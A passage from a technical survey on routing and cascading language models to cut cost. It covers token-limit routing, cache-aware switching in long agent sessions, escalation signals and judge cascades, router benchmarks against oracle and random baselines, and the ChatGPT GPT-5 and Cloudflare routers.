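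In *R2-ROUTER*, Xue, Lou and colleagues (2026) train a router to choose a model and a length limit together. They had 15 open models answer 30,968 queries under 15 limits, from 10 to 4,000 tokens, and also without a stated limit. A judge graded the answers, and the router learned from the grades to predict each model's quality at each length. It picks the combination with the best trade-off and adds an instruction such as "use at most 100 tokens" to the prompt.

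R2-Router reached an average quality of 0.8 at a fifth to a quarter of the cost of the other routers tested. Telling the models to be concise did not eliminate this advantage, because the other routers still avoided the expensive models. The method requires models that obey a token limit, and large models mostly did. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 stayed within about 10% of a 100-token limit more than 97% of the time. Models with fewer than 4 billion parameters usually overran the tightest limit, but they are so cheap that this hardly matters.

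A judge made the training labels, and judges can favour long or short answers, so these results could partly reflect the judge's bias. Xue and colleagues guarded against this more carefully than most. They had 30 experts rate 500 of the answers and chose the judge whose scores best matched the experts' ratings, with a correlation of 0.82. R2-Router still led when a different judge graded the test. It also beat the strongest rival by 4 to 8 points in all seven categories of RouterArena, a benchmark that compares answers with a key.

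The same approach works for models that reason before answering. Several providers let customers limit how many tokens a model uses for thinking, and a router can learn how much each limit lowers quality. With such models included, R2-Router scored 71.6 on RouterArena, and the better of the two rivals tested scored 66.9. For a company whose models use most of their tokens on reasoning, the choice of limit may matter more than the choice of model.

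### Long conversations and agent sessions

In a conversation, the cost of using a model also depends on which model answered the earlier turns. Each new turn sends the whole history again. To avoid reprocessing it, the provider stores the model's intermediate results, known as the KV cache, and charges less for the cached part of the prompt. In 2025, for example, Claude Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens of new input and $0.30 per million tokens of cached input. One model normally can't use another's cache, so switching models means paying full price for the history.

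Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, worked out what this means for coding agents, which repeatedly edit files, run tests and read the results. They analysed 600 public records of such sessions, typically 60 to 134 turns long. With nearly perfect caching, 98.6% of input tokens would come from the cache, and an estimate that ignored caching would be about seven times too high. (If caching were only half as effective, the estimate would be 1.45 times too high.)

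A cheaper model that takes over for a single turn has to read the conversation history uncached, so it saves on input only if its full price is below the strong model's cached price. Suppose the strong model costs $3 per million input tokens, or $0.30 if they are cached, and the history is 100,000 tokens long. Reading the history from the strong model's cache costs 3 cents. Reading it with a model priced at $0.15 per million costs 1.5 cents, but with a model priced at $0.60 it costs 6 cents, even though that model's list price is 80% lower than the strong model's.

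The same calculation works for Anthropic's current models, assuming cached input costs a tenth of the normal price. With a history of 100,000 tokens, switching from Opus to Sonnet means paying 20 cents for Sonnet to read the history, instead of 4 cents for Opus to read it from its cache. After that, Sonnet reads its own cache for 2 cents a turn, which is 2 cents less than Opus, so the switch takes eight more turns to pay for itself, ignoring the price of the replies. Switching to Haiku would save money immediately, because it would read the history for 1 cent. Above 100,000 tokens, though, Haiku's price rises fivefold, and reading the history would cost more than staying with Opus.

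A router can include all this in its estimate of c. *SCX Router* (2026) uses an α-weighted score like the one above. It calculates the cost of the history at the cached price for the current model, allowing for the chance that the cache has expired, and at the full price for every other model. The router becomes less likely to switch models as a conversation grows.

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MultiTurnRoute*, go further and track how much of the conversation each model has cached, including models that answered several turns ago. Their estimate is

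cost = input price × prompt length − cache discount × cached tokens + output price × reply length.

Suppose a prompt is 10,000 tokens long. Model A charges $1 per million tokens and has cached 2,000 of them, while model B charges $2 and has cached 9,000. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the prompt costs 0.82 cents on A and 0.38 cents on B, even though B has the higher list price.

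Conversation history affects quality as well as cost. After a discussion of COVID symptoms, "what should I eat?" is a medical question, but a router that uses only the last message lacks the context to detect this. On the other hand, a long block of code earlier in the conversation can outweigh an unrelated follow-up in the router's decision. The router in *MultiTurnRoute* therefore learns how much weight to give the history for each query. On conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats, it matched the strongest model's quality at 59% of the reference cost, compared with 74% for the best competing method. Its advantage grew with the length of the conversation. It needed 65% of the reference cost for conversations of two turns and 45% for those of eight or more, while a router that ignored the cache needed 86% and 92%.

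However, staying with one model can lower accuracy or raise costs. *Switchcraft* (2026) compared several policies for requests that require a model to call software tools. Choosing a model on the first turn and keeping it cost 19.2% less than choosing again on every turn, but accuracy fell by 5.74 points. Choosing again but keeping the current model whenever it was still good enough had little effect on accuracy and raised the cost by 7.3%. Even with a cache, an expensive model can cost more than a cheap model without one.

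Another option is to keep using the strong model for the main task and give the cheap one only part of the work, such as summarising a long test log. The strong model keeps its cache and has less to read on every later turn. Kumar and Pandey calculate that the savings can cover the added cost within a single turn, but in their simulations this was no cheaper than cutting the log short. Most tool outputs in these sessions were already brief, with medians of 118 to 286 tokens, so there was little to save. Kumar and Pandey did not test whether a summary leads to better work than a shortened log.

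Operators who run their own models can also try to reduce the computation needed to switch between them. *Unified AI Gateway* (2026) proposes converting one model's cache into a form that another can use, or moving caches between machines, instead of processing the history again. In its test with long coding sessions, the first word of a reply arrived 5 to 13 times sooner. Customers who use models through an ordinary API have no access to the caches, so they would need their provider to offer this.

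## Answering first and escalating if needed

A router chooses a model based only on the customer's message. A cascade also uses the cheap model's reply to decide whether to escalate, but the shop pays for that reply and a check on every message, plus a second answer whenever the cascade escalates.

### When a cascade saves money

Let c be the cost of a cheap answer, C the cost of a strong one, and e the share of questions that the cascade escalates. The cascade costs c + eC per question on average, and using the strong model for everything costs C. The cascade is cheaper if c + eC < C, which means

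e < 1 − c/C.

The cascade saves money with our two models, which cost 1 and 10 units, if it escalates fewer than 90% of questions. At Anthropic's prices, the limit is almost 99% for Haiku and Fable but only 50% for Sonnet and Opus, assuming answers of equal length.

If checking an answer costs j, the condition becomes e < 1 − (c + j)/C. A judge that costs 5 units per answer lowers the limit on e in our example from 90% to 40%. Elbakoury and colleagues give an invented example of a workload that costs $30,000 a month on the strongest model. A cascade of three models with an almost free automatic check cuts that bill by a factor of 9.8. If a mid-priced model does the checking, at $0.006 per check, the factor falls to 1.9. They add that any language-model judge would push the factor well below 5, but at their own prices, a judge that costs $0.0006 per check, the same as the cheapest model's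 answer, would leave it at about 6.9.

Escalation also takes time. Suppose the cheap model needs 2 seconds, the judge 1 and the strong model 6. A customer whose reply passes the check waits 3 seconds, and one whose question escalates waits 9. If 22% of questions escalate, the average wait is 4.3 seconds, which is shorter than the strong model's 6, but customers whose questions escalate wait 50% longer than they would with the strong model alone.

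### The 100 questions with an imperfect judge

In our example, the cheap model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 72 correct answers and 6 wrong ones, and escalates the other 22 questions, 8 of which the cheap model had answered correctly.

The strong model correctly answers 78 of the 80 questions that the cheap model gets right (97.5%) and 14 of the 20 that it gets wrong (70%). If these rates hold for the escalated questions, the strong model correctly answers 7.8 of the 8 that the cheap model got right and 9.8 of the 14 that it got wrong. Adding the 72 correct answers kept from the cheap model gives 72 + 7.8 + 9.8 = 89.6. The two models together cost 100 + 22 × 10 = 320 units, or 3.2 per question, plus the cost of judging. The strong model alone gets 92 correct at 10 units per question.

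The next table repeats the calculation for other judges. Its last column shows how many correct answers the shop would get for the same money, excluding the cost of judging, if it sent randomly chosen questions straight to the strong model.

| Judge accepts (correct / wrong answers) | Questions escalated | Correct answers | Cost per question | Correct with random routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 20 | 94.0 | 3.0 | 82.7 |
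| 90% / 30% | 22 | 89.6 | 3.2 | 82.9 |
| 95% / 70% | 10 | 84.1 | 2.0 | 81.3 |
| 70% / 60% | 32 | 85.0 | 4.2 | 84.3 |
| 78% / 78% | 22 | 82.6 | 3.2 | 82.9 |

A perfect judge reaches the maximum of 94. A judge that accepts 70% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones escalates more questions than the original judge but gets fewer correct answers. A judging fee of about 0.55 units per question would erase its lead over random routing, compared with 5 units for the original judge. A judge that can't tell right from wrong does slightly worse than random routing, because the shop pays twice for every escalated question.

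The strong model gets 92% of all questions right but only 80% of the escalated ones, because the judge escalates mostly hard questions. Using 92% for the escalated questions would predict 92.2 correct answers instead of 89.6. Elbakoury and colleagues found the same effect with real models. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna answered first, then rated its confidence in the answer in a second call, and GPT-6.1 Sol took over when the rating was low. Sol got 97.9% of all the problems right but only 94.1% of the escalated ones.

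The full cascade matched Sol's accuracy at less than half the cost (a factor of 2.19). Without counting the cost of the confidence ratings, the factor would have been 2.70. In a follow-up on 2,500 new problems, a router given only the question did no better than random routing at the same cost, so for this task the useful information seems to have been in the answers.

### FrugalGPT and AutoMix

In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made the best-known early case for cascades of language models. They trained DistilBERT, a model far smaller than any in their cascade, to predict from a question and an answer whether the answer is right. A search procedure then chose three models, their order, and the score each answer needed to be accepted. One task was to tell from a news headline which way the gold price had moved. The cascade accepted an answer from GPT-J if it scored above 0.96,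 then one from J1-L if it scored above 0.37, and otherwise called GPT-4. On this task, the cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was about 1.5 points more accurate.

A cascade can beat its best member because cheap models are sometimes right where expensive ones are wrong. On about 6% of the headlines, GPT-J was right and GPT-4 was wrong, and a good scorer keeps some of those GPT-J answers. The cascade matched the accuracy of the best single model at 98% lower cost on the headlines, 73% lower on a legal task and 59% lower on questions about a passage. The headline task, where the saving was largest, has only four possible answers, which probably made it easy for a small scorer to learn. The scorer also needs labelled examples that resemble the questions it will be used on, so the shop would have to grade some of its own replies first.

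*AutoMix* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) replaces the trained scorer with the small model itself. In one example, a passage states that the Chinese emperor Shen Nong first drank tea in about 2737 BC, but Llama 2 13B answered 1990. When the researchers gave the model the passage and its answer and asked whether the answer was correct, the model rejected it. AutoMix asks for this verdict several times and uses the share of "correct" verdicts as the confidence score.

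AutoMix's router then decides what to do with a low score. It treats the question's difficulty as unobservable and the score as a noisy measure of it. It needs as few as 50 examples to learn how scores relate to each model's actual performance. On some data, the lowest scores went with questions that neither model could answer, so the router kept the small model's answer and avoided the cost of escalating. In our example, both models fail on 6 questions, and escalating all of them would waste 60 units.

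Aggarwal and colleagues measured the quality gained per additional unit of cost. With AutoMix, this gain was 9% to 157% higher than with switching everything to GPT-4, depending on the small model and the dataset. A plain threshold on the confidence score did nearly as well in most cases, so the self-checks seem to have mattered more than the elaborate router. These results assume that GPT-4 costs 60 to 200 times as much as the small model, which makes a second small call almost free. At our price ratio of 10, a check that costs as much as the answer would raise the cascade's cost from 3.2 to 4.2 units. The method also needs a text to check the answer against. The shop can use its returns policy, but a general chatbot often has no such text.

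### Signals for escalation

Later cascades mostly use one of five signals:

| Signal | Additional cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the tokens in the answer | Almost none | The model may be confidently wrong |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Several cheap answers | A mistake that recurs looks like certainty |
| Trained scorer | Labelled examples, then very little | Unfamiliar questions |
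| Judge | At least one model call per answer | It may make the same mistakes as the model it checks |
| Outside test, such as running code | The cost of the test | Few tasks have one, and it covers only what it tests |

Sampling several answers to decide whether to escalate is expensive when the small model is not much cheaper than the strong one. *Agreement-Based Cascading*, as *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) describes it, escalates when several models disagree, and the same test works with several answers from one model. Five answers per question would raise the cost of our cascade from 3.2 units to 7.2. The extra cost matters less in the setting that *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) studies, where the small model runs on the user's own device and the strong one runs elsewhere. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) instead tries to save money by handing over to the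 stronger model partway through an answer that is likely to fail.

*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) compared nine signals for deciding when to escalate, using eight models and five benchmarks. None of the signals needs additional model calls; five come from token probabilities and four from small trained predictors. Two-model cascades beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points. A predictor of how much the next model would improve on the current answer gave the largest gains on three benchmarks, but one of the smallest on MMLU. Plain token probabilities came close to the best result on most benchmarks, so they are a sensible place to start if the provider reveals them.

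A judge's stated confidence can be a terrible guide to whether an answer is right. In another experiment by Elbakoury and colleagues, small Qwen models answered questions about a supplied text. One checker accepted answers when its confidence was at least 90 out of 100, and 81% of the answers it accepted were wrong. A simple program that compared answers with the text accepted only 27% of the answers, but none of the accepted answers were wrong. A cascade built on this program got 77% of the questions right and cost 12% more than the best single model, which got 67% right.

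An outside test catches only the errors it checks for. If a model extracts an account number and a total from an invoice, a program can confirm that both are numbers, but a wrong account number will still pass. Similarly, code that passes its tests may fail on a case that nobody thought to test.

### Whether the strong model will do better

Even a signal that reliably detects wrong answers can waste money, because escalation helps only if the next answer is right. Bouchard gives a formula for this. For a two-model cascade, the average gain in accuracy over random escalation, taken over all escalation rates from 0 to 100%, is

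gain = Γ(cheap) − Γ(strong), where Γ = π(1 − π)(AUROC − ½).

Here π is a model's accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the confidence score is higher on a random question the model gets right than on a random one it gets wrong. The score comes from the cheap model's answer, but the formula also depends on how well that score predicts the strong model's success.

In our example, π is 0.80 for the cheap model and 0.92 for the strong one. Suppose the score has an AUROC of 0.9 for the cheap model. If the score reflects only whether the cheap answer is right, its AUROC for the strong model is 0.74, and the average gain is 4.6 points. If it also reflects how hard the question is for both models, its AUROC for the strong model might also be 0.9. The gain then falls to 3.5 points, because we spend more of the money on questions that the strong model also gets wrong.

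This may be why longer cascades rarely help. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model added at most 0.43 points in Bouchard's tests. When Bouchard simulated scores with an AUROC of 0.9 that reflected only the current model's correctness, a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks. The benefit disappeared when the scores also reflected shared difficulty.

Escalation can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, as it would on the two questions that only our cheap model gets right. *Signed Rescue Routing* (2026) therefore estimates the chance that escalation will fix a wrong answer separately from the chance that it will do harm. *EpiArb* (2026) looks inside decision models for signs that a slower model will fix a doubtful case.

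Once the cheap model has answered, its price no longer matters in deciding whether to escalate. Escalation is worthwhile if the expected gain in correctness, times the value of a correct answer, exceeds the full price of the strong model. In our example, the cheap model is right on 36% of the rejected questions and the strong model on 80%, so escalating them costs about 23 units per additional correct answer. Escalating the accepted questions too would cost about 325 units per additional correct answer.

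### Combining routing and cascading

A cascade always starts with the cheap model, even when the question is obviously too hard for it. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, remove this restriction with a method they call cascade routing. Before each call, the system considers every set of models that includes the ones it has already called. It scores each set by estimating the quality of the set's best answer and subtracting the set's cost, multiplied by a weight λ. If the set with the highest score contains models it hasn't called, it calls the cheapest of them. Otherwise it stops.

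Suppose two models cost 0.5 and 1, and their estimated qualities for a question are 0.5 and 0.8. With λ at 0.1, the cheap model scores 0.45 and the strong one 0.70, so the system starts with the strong model. If it lowers its quality estimate to 0.1 after seeing the strong model's answer, it then tries the cheap model. With λ at 1, it would start with the cheap model, like an ordinary cascade.

The table compares the methods by the area under the curve of quality against cost, where higher is better.

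| Task | Random mix of models | Router | Ordinary cascade | Cascade routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench, ten models) | 40.5 | 40.5 | 38.5 | 54.2 |
| Mathematics and coding, with a specialist model for each | 45.2 | 58.2 | 47.0 | 58.2 |
| Multiple-choice questions, Llama models | 74.3 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 75.5 |

On the software bugs, a router couldn't choose well from the bug report alone, whereas the cascades could run tests on each attempted fix. The ordinary cascade still did poorly, because with a pass-or-fail signal it had to either accept everything or keep escalating until a fix passed. With the specialists, the router could tell from the question which model to use, and seeing an answer didn't help further. On the multiple-choice questions, the only signal was token probabilities, and every method performed about as well as a random mix of models.

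The bug-fixing result is an upper bound because Dekoninck and colleagues let the system use the benchmark's grading tests, which a developer with a new bug wouldn't have.

### Escalating from one judge to another

The same approach can reduce the cost of judging. A cheap judge compares two answers, and a stronger one takes over if the first is unsure. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) adds a guaranteed level of agreement with people. The user chooses the level, such as 85%, and the system gives a verdict only where it can maintain that level. If even the last judge is unsure, the system abstains.

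To estimate a judge's confidence, Jung and colleagues prompt it five times, each time with a few examples of preferences from a different human annotator. They average the probabilities the judge gives each verdict and use the higher average as its confidence. On AlpacaEval, this reduced the typical gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with people to 10 points, from 22 with the judge's ordinary probability. The gap was still only 11 points when the examples had random labels, so most of the improvement came from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating real annotators.

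The threshold is set using about 500 comparisons with human labels. The procedure starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the comparisons above the threshold and calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. It stops before this limit exceeds the rate the user allows. For example, if the user wants 80% agreement and accepts a 10% risk that the guarantee fails, a single judge may disagree with people on at most 14 of 100 comparisons above the threshold. If 20 disagreements were allowed, a judge whose true agreement rate is just under 80% would pass by chance about half the time.

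In a cascade, the procedure sets each judge's threshold using the comparisons that earlier judges left undecided, and divides the 10% risk among the judges. With three judges, each may disagree on only 12 of 100 comparisons.

Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena comparisons, where GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 85%, the cascade judged 63% of the comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 supplied only 17.5% of the verdicts. In a harder test, the calibration set and the test set contained answers from different chat models:

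| Target agreement | Average agreement | Share of comparisons judged |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 73.4% | 100% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 91.4% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 72.1% |
| 85% | 85.2% | 55.4% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 31.8% |

A company that wanted 90% agreement would have to leave more than two thirds of these comparisons undecided or give them to people.

Whether the cascade saves money depends on how many prompts each judge gets. With five prompts per judge and a target of 85%, it cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every comparison. With one prompt per judge, it cost 34% less than GPT-4 and judged 61% of the comparisons. Using five prompts instead of one raised coverage by only about two percentage points and more than quadrupled the cost.

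The guarantee assumes that new comparisons come from the same source as the calibration set. The test with different chat models is reassuring, but its requests still came from the same website. The guarantee is also an average over everything the system judges. If half the shop's comparisons are about set-up and half are about returns, the judge could agree with staff on 95% of the first half and 75% of the second and still meet a target of 85%. The guarantee also only covers agreement with the majority of people, who may be wrong.

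People disagreed more on the comparisons that the system left undecided, so these are not a random sample. People agreed with the majority 82% of the time on those comparisons and 90% on the ones the system judged. A win rate computed only from the judged comparisons would therefore describe only the clearer cases. A router trained on them would have no labels for the less clear cases unless staff supplied them.

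*SCOPE* (2026) offers a similar guarantee with a different measure of uncertainty. Both methods apply to comparisons of two answers. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends the idea to larger sets of options by first narrowing them down.

Recent work often puts a decision model first because it is fast. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) accepts the verdicts of one such model, Jev, when it is confident and calls a reasoning judge when it isn't. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that cascades starting with Jev could match the best language-model judge on seven datasets for less than half its cost, and for under 6% of its cost on one of them. However, the cascades were rarely much more accurate than the best single judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) attributes this to shared mistakes. Where Jev was confidently wrong, about 96% of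 the language models' verdicts were wrong in the same way, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent, so escalating those cases would have cost more and changed very few verdicts.

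## Whether routing delivers its savings

Suppose the shop installs a router and pays 63% less than it would have with the strong model alone. The router may have contributed little to that saving. Using the cheap model for every message would have cut the bill by 90%, and sending a random share of messages to the strong model could have cut it by the same 63%. To find out what the router contributes, the shop has to compare it with policies that need no router.

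### Baselines and the oracle router

In our 100-question example, the cheap model alone gets 80 right at 1 unit per question, and the strong model gets 92 right at 10. Randomly splitting the questions between them can achieve any average cost in between.

The upper limit is the oracle router, an imaginary router that always picks the cheapest model that answers correctly. It sends the strong model only the 14 questions that need it and sends the cheap model the other 86, including the 6 that both models get wrong. That costs 86 + 140 = 226 units, or 2.26 per question, and gets 94 questions right. Random mixing at the same cost sends 14% of questions to the strong model and gets 80 + 0.14 × 12, or about 81.7, right.

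A real router falls in between. Say the shop's router sends 30 questions to the strong model, including 9 of the 14 that need it and 1 of the 2 that only the cheap model gets right. The shop then gets 80 + 9 − 1 = 88 correct answers.

| Policy | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Always cheap | 80 | 1.00 |
| Random mixing at the oracle's cost | 81.7 | 2.26 |
| Oracle router | 94 | 2.26 |
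| Random mixing at the real router's cost | 83.6 | 3.70 |
| Real router | 88 | 3.70 |
| Always strong | 92 | 10.00 |

The shop could truthfully advertise that its router keeps 96% of the strong model's quality at 63% lower cost, but the cheap model alone keeps 87% at 90% lower cost. The router gets 4.4 more answers right than random mixing at the same cost. Random mixing would need 7 units per question to match the router's 88 correct answers, so the router saves 47% compared with random mixing.

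A router that chooses among more than two models should also be compared with the best single model. If one model in the pool beats the router at the same price or less, the company should use that model instead.

### The cost–quality curve

Most routers have a setting, such as the α described earlier, that trades quality against cost. Each value of the setting gives one cost and one level of quality, and plotting these points gives a cost–quality curve. Randomly splitting queries between two models in different proportions gives a straight line between the models' points, so a useful router's curve has to rise above that line.

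The area under the curve, divided by the width of the cost range, is the average quality over all budgets in that range. In our example, this average is 86.0 for random mixing and 93.0 for the oracle. If we draw straight lines from the real router's one point to the points for the two models, the router's average is 88.2.

This is convenient for comparing routers without choosing a budget, but it can mislead. Budgets above 3.7 units make up 70% of the range here, and the shop may not intend to spend that much. A router with the larger area can still be the worse choice at the shop's budget.

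### Most routers perform about equally well

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, tested ten routing methods on 21 datasets with 33 models. For one half of the study they used 20 small models of similar size, so the question was whether a router could improve quality, leaving cost aside. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average scores:

| Policy | Average score |
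|---|---|
| Random choice of model | 48.8 |
| Best single model | 68.0 |
| Best router | 71.9 |
| Best model for each dataset | 73.1 |
| Oracle router | 91.6 |

The best router covered only about a sixth of the distance from the best single model to the oracle, and one router, RouterDC, scored 61.3, well below the best single model. The top routers came close to a policy of using the best model for each dataset. They had apparently learned to tell mathematics from coding, for example, but little about which question within a subject a given model would get right. (Li and colleagues picked the best single model after seeing the results, which slightly favours that baseline.)

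The other half of the study used 13 leading models that differed widely in price. With these models, several recent routing methods, including OpenRouter's commercial router, neither beat the best single model nor reliably cut costs without losing quality.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, found much the same with 21 routers on five benchmarks. The top five methods differed by an average of 0.22 percentage points, while the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. A plain nearest-neighbour router had one of the two highest scores on every benchmark. *Rethinking Predictive Modeling for LLM Routing* (2025) had already reported that a well-tuned nearest-neighbour router matches or beats more complex ones and holds up better on unfamiliar queries. *LLM Router* (2026) tested several more elaborate designs, including one trained on a judge's graded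 labels, and found no improvement distinguishable from noise.

A company building its first router should therefore probably start with nearest neighbours and put its effort into grading answers accurately. More data and better encoders help a little. Lu and colleagues increased the number of training queries from about 23,000 to 302,000, encoded them with larger models and fine-tuned those models, which together raised the accuracy of eight routers by an average of 1.24 points.

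Most of the gap between routers and the oracle comes from questions that few models can answer. On a benchmark with nine models, questions that at most three of them got right made up 14% of the total but 65% of the gap. Routers tend to send these questions to the models with the best overall records, which often get them wrong. Lu and colleagues suggest that a router may need to see part of an answer to do better, which would make it more like a cascade.

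The oracle also overstates the gap a router could close, because it gets credit for lucky guesses. If 20 models guess at random on a four-option question, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one is right, and the oracle will pick it. Lu and colleagues tested for this by taking ten answers from each model and using the majority result. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so luck explains little of the gap on their benchmark. It may explain more in a bigger pool of weaker models.

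### Paying for the strongest model when a cheaper one would do

Routers can waste money even when every answer is correct. A router might estimate that a strong model has a 97% chance of answering a question correctly and a cheap one 95%. If it simply picks the model most likely to be right within its budget, it will choose the strong one, even on a question that both would get right.

Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, tested routers on RouterBench, a collection of answers from 11 models. As the budget rose, several routers sent nearly every query to GPT-4, the strongest model. An oracle, which knows in advance how well each model will answer, used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of queries. For about 95% of queries, at least two models with different prices did equally well, so routers could often overpay without getting a better answer.

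To find the cause, they split each router's scores into a model's average over all queries and its deviation from that average on the given query. With the averages alone, three types of router preferred the more expensive of two equally good models 93% to 99% of the time. With the deviations alone, they did so 46% to 49% of the time, which is about chance. The routers had mostly learned that GPT-4 is good on average, which doesn't help decide when a cheaper model is good enough.

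Lai and colleagues also report how much a router must spend to match the strongest model's quality, as a share of the cost of sending every query to that model. In our example, the oracle needs 21%, while the shop's router can match the strong model only by using it for every query. On RouterBench, five of seven existing routers never matched GPT-4 at any budget, and the other two needed at least 97.5% of its cost. Lai and colleagues' method, EquiRouter, needed 89%. On three other benchmarks, EquiRouter needed 78% to 95%, and the best rival needed 87% to 99%.

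EquiRouter learns to rank the models for each query and to choose the cheaper one when two are equally good. The preference for cheaper models made little difference, although it directly addresses the diagnosed problem. Without it, the cost on RouterBench rose only from 89.1% to 89.3%, and by at most 1.5 percentage points elsewhere. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from better ranking.

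A router trained with a penalty for choosing expensive models did not match the strongest model on any of the four benchmarks, while the best router in this study saved 5% to 22% at equal quality. A company that accepts slightly worse answers can save more, but it should then also compare the router with a cheaper single model.

### No router is best at every price

*LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a dozen routers on a pool of 18 open models, using tasks that included general knowledge, long conversations, images and time series. The best router depended on the task and on how much weight cost was given. RouterDC came first on general tasks when only quality counted, but tenth of 11 when cost had the most weight. MLPRouter, a small neural network, was near the bottom on images when only quality counted, but came first once cost had a weight of 0.4 or more.

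Always using the largest model cost the most but averaged only 38.7 over seven test sets, compared with 37.9 for the smallest model and 45.5 for the best router. RouterDC beat the largest model by 14.6% on general tasks alone, and this result is the basis for Feng and colleagues' main claim that learned routers beat the strongest fixed model by that much. Over all seven test sets, RouterDC averaged 36.3, worse than always using the smallest model.

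The comparison also lacks an important baseline. Feng and colleagues tested only the smallest and the largest model as fixed choices, and one of the other 16 might have done better than both. Their results suggest this, because EloRouter, which belongs to a type they describe as ignoring the query and going by each model's overall rating, averaged 44.7, less than a point behind the winner. The video test seems to have only 27 questions, since every router's score on it is a multiple of 1/27, so two different answers could have reversed the order of these two routers. The apparent benefit of routing may come largely from not choosing a model by its size.

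### Benchmark scores and user preferences

A router that does well on questions with known answers may not choose the replies that people like. Lai, Hu and Ye (2026) argue in *RouteJudge* that benchmarks miss differences in tone, detail and patience for slow answers, and they present a public platform that asks users instead. Several routers each recommend a model for a user's query within the same budget. The two most recommended models answer, and the user picks a winner without knowing which model wrote which answer, or marks a tie or "both bad". The platform then credits the routers that recommended the winner.

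This design rarely tests unusual choices, because a router gets no score unless its choice is one of the two most popular. Those unusual choices include picking the only model that has the right answer, which matters most for closing the gap to the oracle.

Feng and colleagues found some evidence that routers rank differently with real users than with simulated ones. When a judge, DeepSeek V3.1, played users with different tastes, a router called GMTRouter came first. When 15 people compared answers in the chat program Slack, it came sixth. The judge was also one of the 18 models that the routers could choose, so it may have favoured routers that picked it. But the Slack test was small, with 234 comparisons, and they used most of the sessions for training. The winner of that test led EloRouter, which ignores the query, by 0.85 points, or at most two comparisons.

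### The GPT-5 router in ChatGPT

The largest public trial of routing began in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5. Until then, ChatGPT had offered a growing menu of models. With GPT-5, a router chose between a fast model and one that reasons at length (Fortune, 2025). An automatic choice made sense because most users didn't know that the models differed, and those who did often couldn't tell which one suited their question.

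The launch drew a backlash, and OpenAI partly retreated the same month. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that users could again choose a mode manually and use the older GPT-4o. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected most people to want Auto.

The router increased the use of reasoning models. Altman said soon after the launch that the share of free users who used them had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. In December 2025, OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. These users then got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default and had to select reasoning themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* reports both the figures and the removal, and Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted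 to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) dates the change to release notes of 11 December.

OpenAI said that these users preferred the standard chat experience. According to a source cited by The Decoder, the router had reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Cost probably mattered too. Free users had hardly used the expensive models before, so a router could only raise the cost of serving them. If 1% of messages had gone to a model that costs ten times as much and the router raised that to 7%, the average cost per message would have risen by about half.

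The router may have sent the right questions to the reasoning model and still lost users who preferred a quick answer, so the withdrawal is not evidence that it chose badly. The routing objectives we have seen include correctness and cost but not waiting time, which seems to have been decisive here.

Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic routing after the December change, and OpenAI said it might bring the router back for free users once the technology improved. The removal also ended the routing of distressed users to models meant for them. The original GPT-5 models have since left ChatGPT's menu. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) gives 13 February 2026 as the retirement date for those models and GPT-4o.

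### Cloudflare's Auto Router

Cloudflare, a company that runs network services for websites, announced a router for other companies' requests in *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026). A classifier on Cloudflare's network scores each request, and the router weighs the expected quality of each model's answer against the price of its tokens. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) lists the classifier's criteria as complexity, ambiguity, stakes, and dependence on context. In Cloudflare's own test, the router cost a third as much as Claude Opus 5.5, and its success rate was ten points lower.

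Whether that is a good result depends on how well random mixing would do. At Anthropic's list prices, Claude Haiku 5.5 costs a fortieth as much as Opus. If answers are equally long, sending a random 32% of requests to Opus and the rest to Haiku costs a third as much as using Opus alone. That mix would be ten points below Opus if Haiku were about 15 points below it. The router beats random mixing if Haiku is further behind than that on Cloudflare's tasks, and does worse if the gap is smaller.

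InfoQ also reports that practitioners doubt whether the stakes score works in long agent sessions. A message such as "yes, go ahead" looks trivial by itself, even if it approves deleting a database.

Another post, Cloudflare's *Cutting our inference bill by 68% by being obsessive about optimization* (2026), describes savings on the company's own AI code reviewer. It attributes them to prompt caching and routing together, so the 68% is not an estimate of what routing alone saves.

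### Vendors' savings claims

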